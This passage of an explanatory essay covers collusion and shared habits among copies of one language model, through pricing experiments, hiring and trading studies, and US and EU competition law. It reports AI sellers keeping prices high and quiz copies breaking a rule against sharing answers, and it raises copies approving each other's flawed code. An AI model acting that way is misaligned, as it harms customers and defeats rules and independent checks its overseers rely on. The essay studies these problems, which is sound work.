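The copies also reacted slightly to each other's prices. With the profitability prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. With the other prompt, the response was about 0.002. Both responses were far smaller than a return to the competitive price. I suspect the expectation of a price war did more to keep prices high than any actual punishment.

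Both sellers charged more than the competitive price even when their prompts differed, although the copy reminded about lower prices charged less and earned more than the other. But the same model ran both sellers in all these experiments, so the experiments don't show how much the shared weights mattered.

### The same model or different models?

Lee compared markets in which four sellers used the same model with markets that mixed models. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market lasted 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The table shows the results for four copies of one model. The final price is the average over the last 50 periods. The last column shows the sellers' profit above the competitive level, as a share of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

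| Four copies of | Typical opening price | Final price | Share of the profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% |

The opening prices are clear evidence of shared habits. Gemini copies opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude copies at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Since both prices are above the monopoly level, the copies usually lowered them during the first 30 periods, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini copies lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude copies only 18%. Prices therefore stayed high mostly because the copies had stopped changing them, not because they punished price cuts.

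A shared habit can hurt the sellers as well as their customers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00 throughout, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. By the market's demand formula, a single seller could have earned about thirteen times as much by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 3.00. Yet in their notes, the copies called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT-5 Nano's copies also earned less than they would have under competition, usually because their prices drifted up to around 3.

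The next table compares each mixed market with the average for the same models when each had a market to itself.

| Sellers | Price, mixed | Price, separate | Profit gain, mixed | Profit gain, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 73% | 48% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 33% | 52% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 35% | 29% |
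| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −4% | 32% |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2.08 | 2% | 40% |

Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion, because the overall difference in profits was not statistically significant. Gemini's presence seems to matter more. Gemini starts at the highest price and stops cutting while its price is still high, and some partners settle near that level. A partner can then profit by charging slightly less than Gemini. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged 1.79 and captured 87% of the possible profit gain, while Gemini charged 1.85 and captured 59%.

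All seven mixed markets had a lower average price than the same models had separately, and in the market with one of each the difference was 0.67. Much of the difference comes from the extreme prices that GPT-5 Nano reached on its own. In the three mixes without it, prices were only 0.02 to 0.15 lower. Mixing models is not a dependable way to keep prices down, since Gemini and Claude together charged slightly more than the monopoly price.

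Other comparisons also suggest that sellers don't need the same weights to keep prices high. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs running the same model colluded about as much as pairs from different developers. A prompt that prohibited collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Differences in instructions and information may matter more than differences in weights. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A "patient" seller's prompt asked it to maximise long-term profit, while a "short-sighted" seller's prompt emphasised immediate profit.

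| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers of the same size | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |

Using models of different sizes hardly lowered the price, but the two models were closely related. Giving sellers different goals or different access to past prices lowered it much more. Copies working for real firms would probably differ in these ways. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found that the model and prompt did not alone determine the outcome. One way of deploying the sellers led copies towards competitive prices, while another let them keep prices high.

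Keppo and colleagues found that prices also fell as the number of sellers grew, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. A high price fails if any seller undercuts it, so each additional seller adds to the risk of failure. Adding copies had the opposite effect in the wiki quiz, where a seeker needed only one holder to post the answer. The fall in prices may depend on the model, since Lee's four Claude copies charged about 44% more than the competitive price.

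The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. As Lee summarises it, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software did not use language models. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for comparable data to exist.

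### When copies harm the firms that use them

High prices usually help sellers at their customers' expense, but in hiring, firms can harm themselves by making similar choices. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms each use an AI agent that reads either CVs or letters. Each firm has places for a quarter of the applicants. An applicant's score is 1 if they are highly productive and 0 if not, plus a random error that depends on the document and is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Applicants with two offers are equally likely to prefer either firm.

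If both agents read CVs, they give each applicant the same score, so the firms make offers to the same people. To fill their places, the firms set the cut-off at 0.5, which half of the applicants exceed. About 69% of highly productive applicants score above it, compared with 31% of the others. Because the two groups are the same size, about 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, fewer applicants get two offers, so each firm loses fewer of its choices to its rival and can raise its cut-off to about 1.05. A highly productive applicant then has a 48% chance of passing each firm's screening and a 73% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.52²). For the other applicants, the chances are 14.6% and 27%. Highly productive applicants therefore make up 73% of recruits at both firms.

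When the agents read the same document instead of different ones, each firm hires about four fewer highly productive recruits in every hundred. Good applicants with misleading CVs also lose their second chance at the other firm. These results come from a calculation, not from real recruitment, and they assume that the two documents are equally informative and have independent errors.

Copies with the same prompt could easily have this problem, since identical agents struggle to choose differently. A single company could give its copies different labels to divide the work, but competing companies write their prompts separately and may not know what each other's agents read.

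### Do investors who use the same AI trade alike?

If many investors ask the same chatbot for advice, they may buy and sell together. Researchers can look for this effect when the chatbot stops working. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock-market hours. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

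During the outages, trading volume by private individuals fell 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market accounted for 11.4% of the variation in returns, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower, and firm-specific volatility was 12.1% lower. He concludes that ChatGPT makes individual investors' mistakes more alike, so the mistakes no longer cancel out.

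The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because a 5.6% fall in private investors' trading seems a small cause for such a large drop in market-wide volatility. The data cover 2,340 stocks, but market-wide news affects them all at once, so the evidence rests on 21 outages. The study found no significant change in how strongly private investors' orders leaned towards buying or selling. If ChatGPT had been leading them all to buy or all to sell, their orders should have become more balanced during outages. The study also had no records of individual accounts or of ChatGPT's answers, so it can't confirm that investors received similar advice.

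Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also studied ChatGPT outages, but found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Both findings could be correct, since investors might overreact together within a day and still help prices reflect companies' prospects over a longer period.

There is also field evidence from cryptocurrency markets. *When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that access to generative AI led to more uniform behaviour there, according to Ballestero and colleagues.

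AI outages mostly affect people who consult an AI service, so they are less useful for studying programs that are already trading. *AIDA* (2026) combined records of 5,868 AI outages with trading data from two blockchains. On one blockchain, operators created new trading programs at about 76% of the usual rate during OpenAI outages. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

Official statements about shared AI models in finance are mostly warnings, not measurements. In a report announced in *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board examined whether AI could create or amplify threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They recommended a measured response, possibly including changes to financial regulation. Canadian securities regulators warned that heavy reliance on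 a few AI models could affect volatility and make trading harder, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

### Evidence against greater uniformity

Some laboratory results suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding, which test whether investors follow the crowd instead of using their own information. Language models relied mainly on their own information and herded less than people. They could still be led to herd when explicitly prompted to maximise profit.

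But resistance to herding is only partly reassuring. Herding in these experiments means imitating other investors, and a model that doesn't do that may still trade like its copies. Copies that read the same news could all wrongly decide to sell without seeing what anyone else had done.

Simulated markets provide some evidence of shared mistakes. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), traders run by language models expected recent price trends to continue, as many human investors do, and the market developed bubbles. Changing the prompts altered this behaviour. It is unclear whether the same would happen in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading live.

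*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found no evidence that negotiations conducted through AI were more alike than negotiations between people, according to Ballestero and colleagues. A buyer and a seller have different roles and conflicting interests, so even two copies of one model would have different prompts. Those prompts may offset some of the effect of shared weights, much as different goals and data did in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

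## When does acting alike amount to collusion?

If two rival firms' AI agents charge the same high price, they may be colluding, or they may just share a habit. Five criteria could help tell which: whether the agents benefit, whether anyone else suffers, whether the agents break a rule, whether they respond to a reward for matching, and whether each reasons about the other.

The table applies these criteria to three cases. In the first, two copies of a model review the same program and miss the same bug because they share a blind spot. In the second, two copies set prices for rival sellers, and both choose 5, the highest price allowed. In the third, copies take a quiz that forbids sharing answers, but they post answers and look them up under the same page title.

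| Criterion | Reviewers | Sellers | Quiz copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents benefit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Others suffer | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| The agents break a rule | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| They respond to a reward for matching | No | Needs a test | Needs a test |
| Each reasons about the other | No | Needs a test | Needs a test |

Copies don't keep the money they earn, so "benefit" has to mean success at the goal in the prompt, such as profit or a correct answer. A copy taking a quiz gains nothing from its own post but can gain if other copies post too. Benefit alone is too broad a criterion, since any successful teamwork would meet it.

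Harm to others is also too broad a test for collusion. The reviewers' mistake harms whoever uses the program, and two shops harm their customers when they independently raise prices after their costs rise.

A broken rule is easier to identify. In the quiz from *More than Independent*, one sentence in the prompt determines whether the behaviour is teamwork or collusion. But looking only for broken rules misses harm that nobody thought to forbid. If the sellers' prompts only tell them to maximise profit, charging 5 doesn't break a rule.

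How copies respond to incentives is better evidence of coordination. Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity that copies show by default "primary algorithmic monoculture", and similarity that they adjust to incentives "strategic algorithmic monoculture". The reviewers' shared mistake is primary. However, even default similarity can be suspicious, depending on how it arose. If a developer trained copies together and rewarded high joint profits, the copies might keep charging high prices after the reward ended.

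Reasoning about the other copy isn't enough either, because every competent seller thinks about what its rivals will charge.

A workable definition has to combine these criteria. Copies collude if each one's choice depends on what it expects of the other, the choices serve their goals, and the result breaks a rule or harms someone. The reviewers don't meet this definition, because neither was responding to the other. The quiz copies probably do, since posting an answer has little point unless someone will read it, though some seem to have posted mainly because a crowded page made posting look normal. The sellers may or may not meet the definition.

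### Tests that separate habit from coordination

An experimenter could remove the incentive by paying each seller a fixed fee whatever price it sets. If the copies still choose 5, habit is enough to explain the price. If the price falls, the copies were pursuing profit, but they weren't necessarily coordinating. Giving each seller its own customers would be a poor substitute, because a seller without rivals also has a reason to charge a high price.

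Replacing one copy with a different model shows how much the match depends on shared weights, but not whether the copies were trying to match. If the remaining copy isn't told about the replacement, its opening price can't change, whatever its motive. Its later prices may change simply because the new rival behaves differently. Similarly, a different model replacing one of the reviewers might find the bug that both copies missed, but it would also find the bug if the copies had noticed it and deliberately kept quiet.

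A third test changes only what each copy is told about the other. If a seller charges more when told that its rival is a copy, its belief about the rival affects its price. That belief may still be unfounded, since models also cooperate in response to similarity scores based on coin tosses. If the price stays the same, the copy may have ignored the statement or already assumed that its rival was similar.

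An experimenter can test whether the match depends on shared wording by giving each copy a different phrasing of the task, order of options or background. If the copies still match, identical prompts weren't the cause. If they stop matching, the result is ambiguous, because the changes could have disrupted a shared habit or removed a focal point that the copies were using on purpose.

Combining tests gives clearer results. Suppose an experimenter varies both the payment and the description of the rival, and finds that a copy chooses 5 at these rates:

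| | Told the rival is a copy | Told the rival is a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid according to profit | 80% | 50% |
| Paid a fixed fee | 45% | 45% |

In this invented example, habit accounts for 45%. A profit motive adds 5 percentage points when the copy expects a different model, but 35 when it expects another copy. The word "copy" has no effect without a profit motive, so the copy probably isn't just responding to the word's suggestion. It is probably keeping its price high because it expects its rival to do the same. Even so, the firms that use the two copies may not have agreed to anything.

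### Why competition law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking this law requires an agreement, which courts describe as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A high price alone is not enough. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal "per se", meaning that a court doesn't need to examine their effects. Courts judge most other restraints by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

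Rivals may lawfully charge the same high price if each decides for itself, even if each keeps its price high only to avoid a price war. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism.

Someone who wants to prove a conspiracy from similar behaviour therefore needs extra evidence, known as "plus factors". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, a motive and conduct that seems to go against a firm's interests may prove little, because both can also result from each firm watching the others.

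Courts infer an agreement when a firm gives up profit that an independent competitor would have taken. Lee's Gemini copies gave up such profit when they kept their price at 3.00. This would look suspicious if human managers had done it, but a shared mistake is a plausible explanation when the sellers are copies, so their failure to undercut is weaker evidence of an agreement.

Competitors can also conspire through a common supplier. Lawyers picture this as a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Each competitor's contract with the supplier may be lawful. To prove that the competitors fixed prices together, a plaintiff must also show an agreement among them, which is the rim of the wheel.

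### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. Appeals courts ruled differently in the two cases, largely because the guests made different allegations.

The Las Vegas case reached the Ninth Circuit in 2025 as *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw). The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices. They didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

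The court upheld the dismissal of their case. It compared the software to a market research firm hired by several hotels. Each hotel learns what guests want but still has the same incentive to win guests from the others. A hotel may choose the software even if it knows that its rivals use it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

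The court in *Gibson* said that its analysis might change if a supplier shared confidential data among competitors. It also didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a supplier binding control over its prices, which could matter for AI agents that set prices without human approval.

In the Atlantic City case, the guests alleged both a common data pool and an agreement among the casino hotels. According to their complaint, each hotel sent Cendyn current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, knowing that the software would use it to recommend prices to competitors. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%.

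Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. Keeping prices high while rooms stood empty therefore seemed to go against each hotel's own interests. The complaint also quoted a former Cendyn executive who had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

In July 2026, the Third Circuit found these allegations enough for the case to continue. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the court didn't find the software illegal or decide how it worked. The judges accepted that businesses can share a tool without conspiring, as when several petrol stations use identical spreadsheets. But they thought the alleged data pool and the hotels' confidence that rivals wouldn't undercut them went well beyond sharing a tool.

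Two sellers that independently buy access to the same language model and don't pool data are more like the petrol stations than the hotels in the Atlantic City complaint. Without other evidence, US courts would probably treat their matching prices as lawful parallel conduct. But a language model, unlike a spreadsheet, might take into account whether the rival seller is using the same model, and neither ruling addresses a price that stays high for that reason.

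### Confidential data in contexts and weights

Copies that work for different firms normally have separate contexts, so one firm's confidential data doesn't reach a rival's copy. But if the developer trains the model on what its customers type, that data could reach the rival's copy through the weights.

The US settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, has separate rules for these two routes. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the software generally may not use competing landlords' non-public data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train the software on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must also let landlords reject the recommendations, and landlords that want the software to accept them automatically must set the conditions themselves.

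When a property has too little rental history, RealPage can use artificial demand or supply curves that contain no confidential data. The settlement still prevents competing properties with different owners from using the same curves, because doing so could align their rents. Copies of an AI model could align prices in much the same way because they share weights, although the settlement covers only RealPage's products.

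The Justice Department sued RealPage and six landlords, alleging that they unlawfully shared sensitive information and agreed to use software that they knew would align rents. A court approved the settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

A separate case brought by renters settled for nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords is still open, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial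 Delayed*. These settlements are therefore better evidence of what regulators and companies will accept than of what the law requires.

A California law, AB 325, goes further. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. The definition isn't limited to confidential data, so it could arguably cover a language model that two sellers use to read each other's public prices.

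Meeting the definition isn't enough to break the law, though. AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm to adopt its recommendations (Pillsbury, 2025). The law has also made it easier to bring a case since January 2026. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but those facts don't have to tend to rule out independent action (California Legislature, *AB 325*). Two firms whose copies simply charge the same price would still have a good defence at trial.

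European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case (2016), travel agencies used a common booking system whose operator announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't avoid liability by blaming an algorithm for its prices. But EU law allows firms to adapt independently to their rivals' behaviour, so the fact that firms use copies of the same model would, on its own, be weak evidence of a concerted practice.

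### When the hub is a language model

In May 2026, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, imagined in *Old Crime, New Code* two competitors that give the same language model confidential data and follow the prices it recommends. The model could serve as the hub of a conspiracy if each firm understood that its data would affect the other's recommendations. Glad noted that most AI providers train on user inputs by default, though terms for business customers often differ.

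Glad also asked who has the necessary intent when a model designs the pricing rule or an AI agent contacts a competitor's agent. In Glad's view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to the system and rely on it, and depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge.

The speech wasn't a ruling, and Glad said it didn't preview a theory for bringing charges. The speech also described the Atlantic City case as dismissed, but the Third Circuit revived the case two months later.

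This approach works well when managers knowingly use a shared model to avoid competing. It helps less when two copies settle on a high price that neither firm's managers expected. The managers might later notice the high profits and leave the copies running. Their knowledge would make the arrangement look worse, but under the reasoning in *Gibson*, knowing that rivals use the same software is not the same as agreeing with them.

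### Can one agent conspire with itself?

One objection is that copies of a model are really a single agent, and nobody can conspire with themselves. US competition law has a similar rule for companies. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They have the same economic interests, so an agreement between them doesn't join two independent competitors.

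If one retailer uses two copies to set prices in its own two shops, the copies are not colluding, because a single business may coordinate its prices however it likes. If the copies work for rival retailers, each retailer should want to win customers from the other. The law protects these "independent centers of decision-making", so the number of businesses matters more than whether the copies count as one mind or several.

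In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the National Football League's teams argued that they acted as a single entity when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company. The Supreme Court disagreed because the teams were separate businesses that could have competed for licensing deals. Similarly, rival retailers don't become one business by using the same model.

Treating the copies as one agent might make the arrangement look more like collusion. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, asked whether "a guy named Bob" should be allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every competitor and tell them all what to charge. If not, she suggested, an algorithm probably shouldn't be allowed to either. A single agent pricing for two rivals would resemble Bob more closely than two separate agents would, although copies that share no data would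 lack the confidential information that made Bob's role troubling.

The company rule is also a poor guide to safety within one organisation. If a copy knowingly approves another copy's flawed code, competition law doesn't apply, because no rival is involved, but the company has still lost the independent check it relied on. Two employees of the same firm can likewise conspire to steal from it.

### Who should be responsible?

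The people who instruct the copies, the companies that deploy them and the developer that trained them could all share responsibility. It makes sense to start by asking what each party knew and could have changed.

The easiest case is a manager who uses an AI agent to carry out a price-fixing agreement. Glad warned that saying "the model did it" would not count as compliance, and that engineers, product managers and account managers could face personal charges if their own conduct broke the law. Someone who only told an agent to maximise profit, without knowing that a rival used the same model, is much less to blame.

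The deploying company has more control than an individual user. It writes the standing instructions, can see and override the prices, and keeps the profit. It can also test its own copy of the model by changing what the prompt says about the rival. But it may not be able to find out which model the rival uses, and asking the rival could start an exchange of sensitive information.

The developer is often the only party that can tell that competitors are using copies of one model. It can test how those copies behave together before releasing the model, and it can change the weights if the copies collude. Monitoring real prices would be riskier, because the developer would have to look at confidential data from several competitors. If it used those data to adjust their prices, it could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke cartel.

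The case against RealPage shows that US authorities are willing to sue both a supplier and its customers. However, the Justice Department alleged that RealPage designed its software to align prices and that the landlords knew this. The developer of a general-purpose language model may have had no such aim. The case for holding it responsible would be stronger if its own tests had shown that copies of the model tend to keep prices high and it had sold them to competing firms without a warning.

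Responsibility is different in the other two cases. When two reviewers miss the same bug, the company that counted them as independent checks bears much of the blame, unless the developer had assured it that they were independent. When quiz copies ignore a ban on sharing, the developer is responsible for how reliably its model follows instructions, and whoever runs the copies is responsible for giving them a place to share. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI both developed the model and ran the copies.

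The hardest case is when customers pay a high price that nobody planned. Neither firm agreed to anything, and the developer may not have foreseen it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act probably gives those customers no remedy. A regulator could try to prevent the problem by requiring competing firms to use different models, much like RealPage's restriction on shared curves. But different models can also keep prices high, so the regulator would have to check prices as well as whether the firms' models differ.
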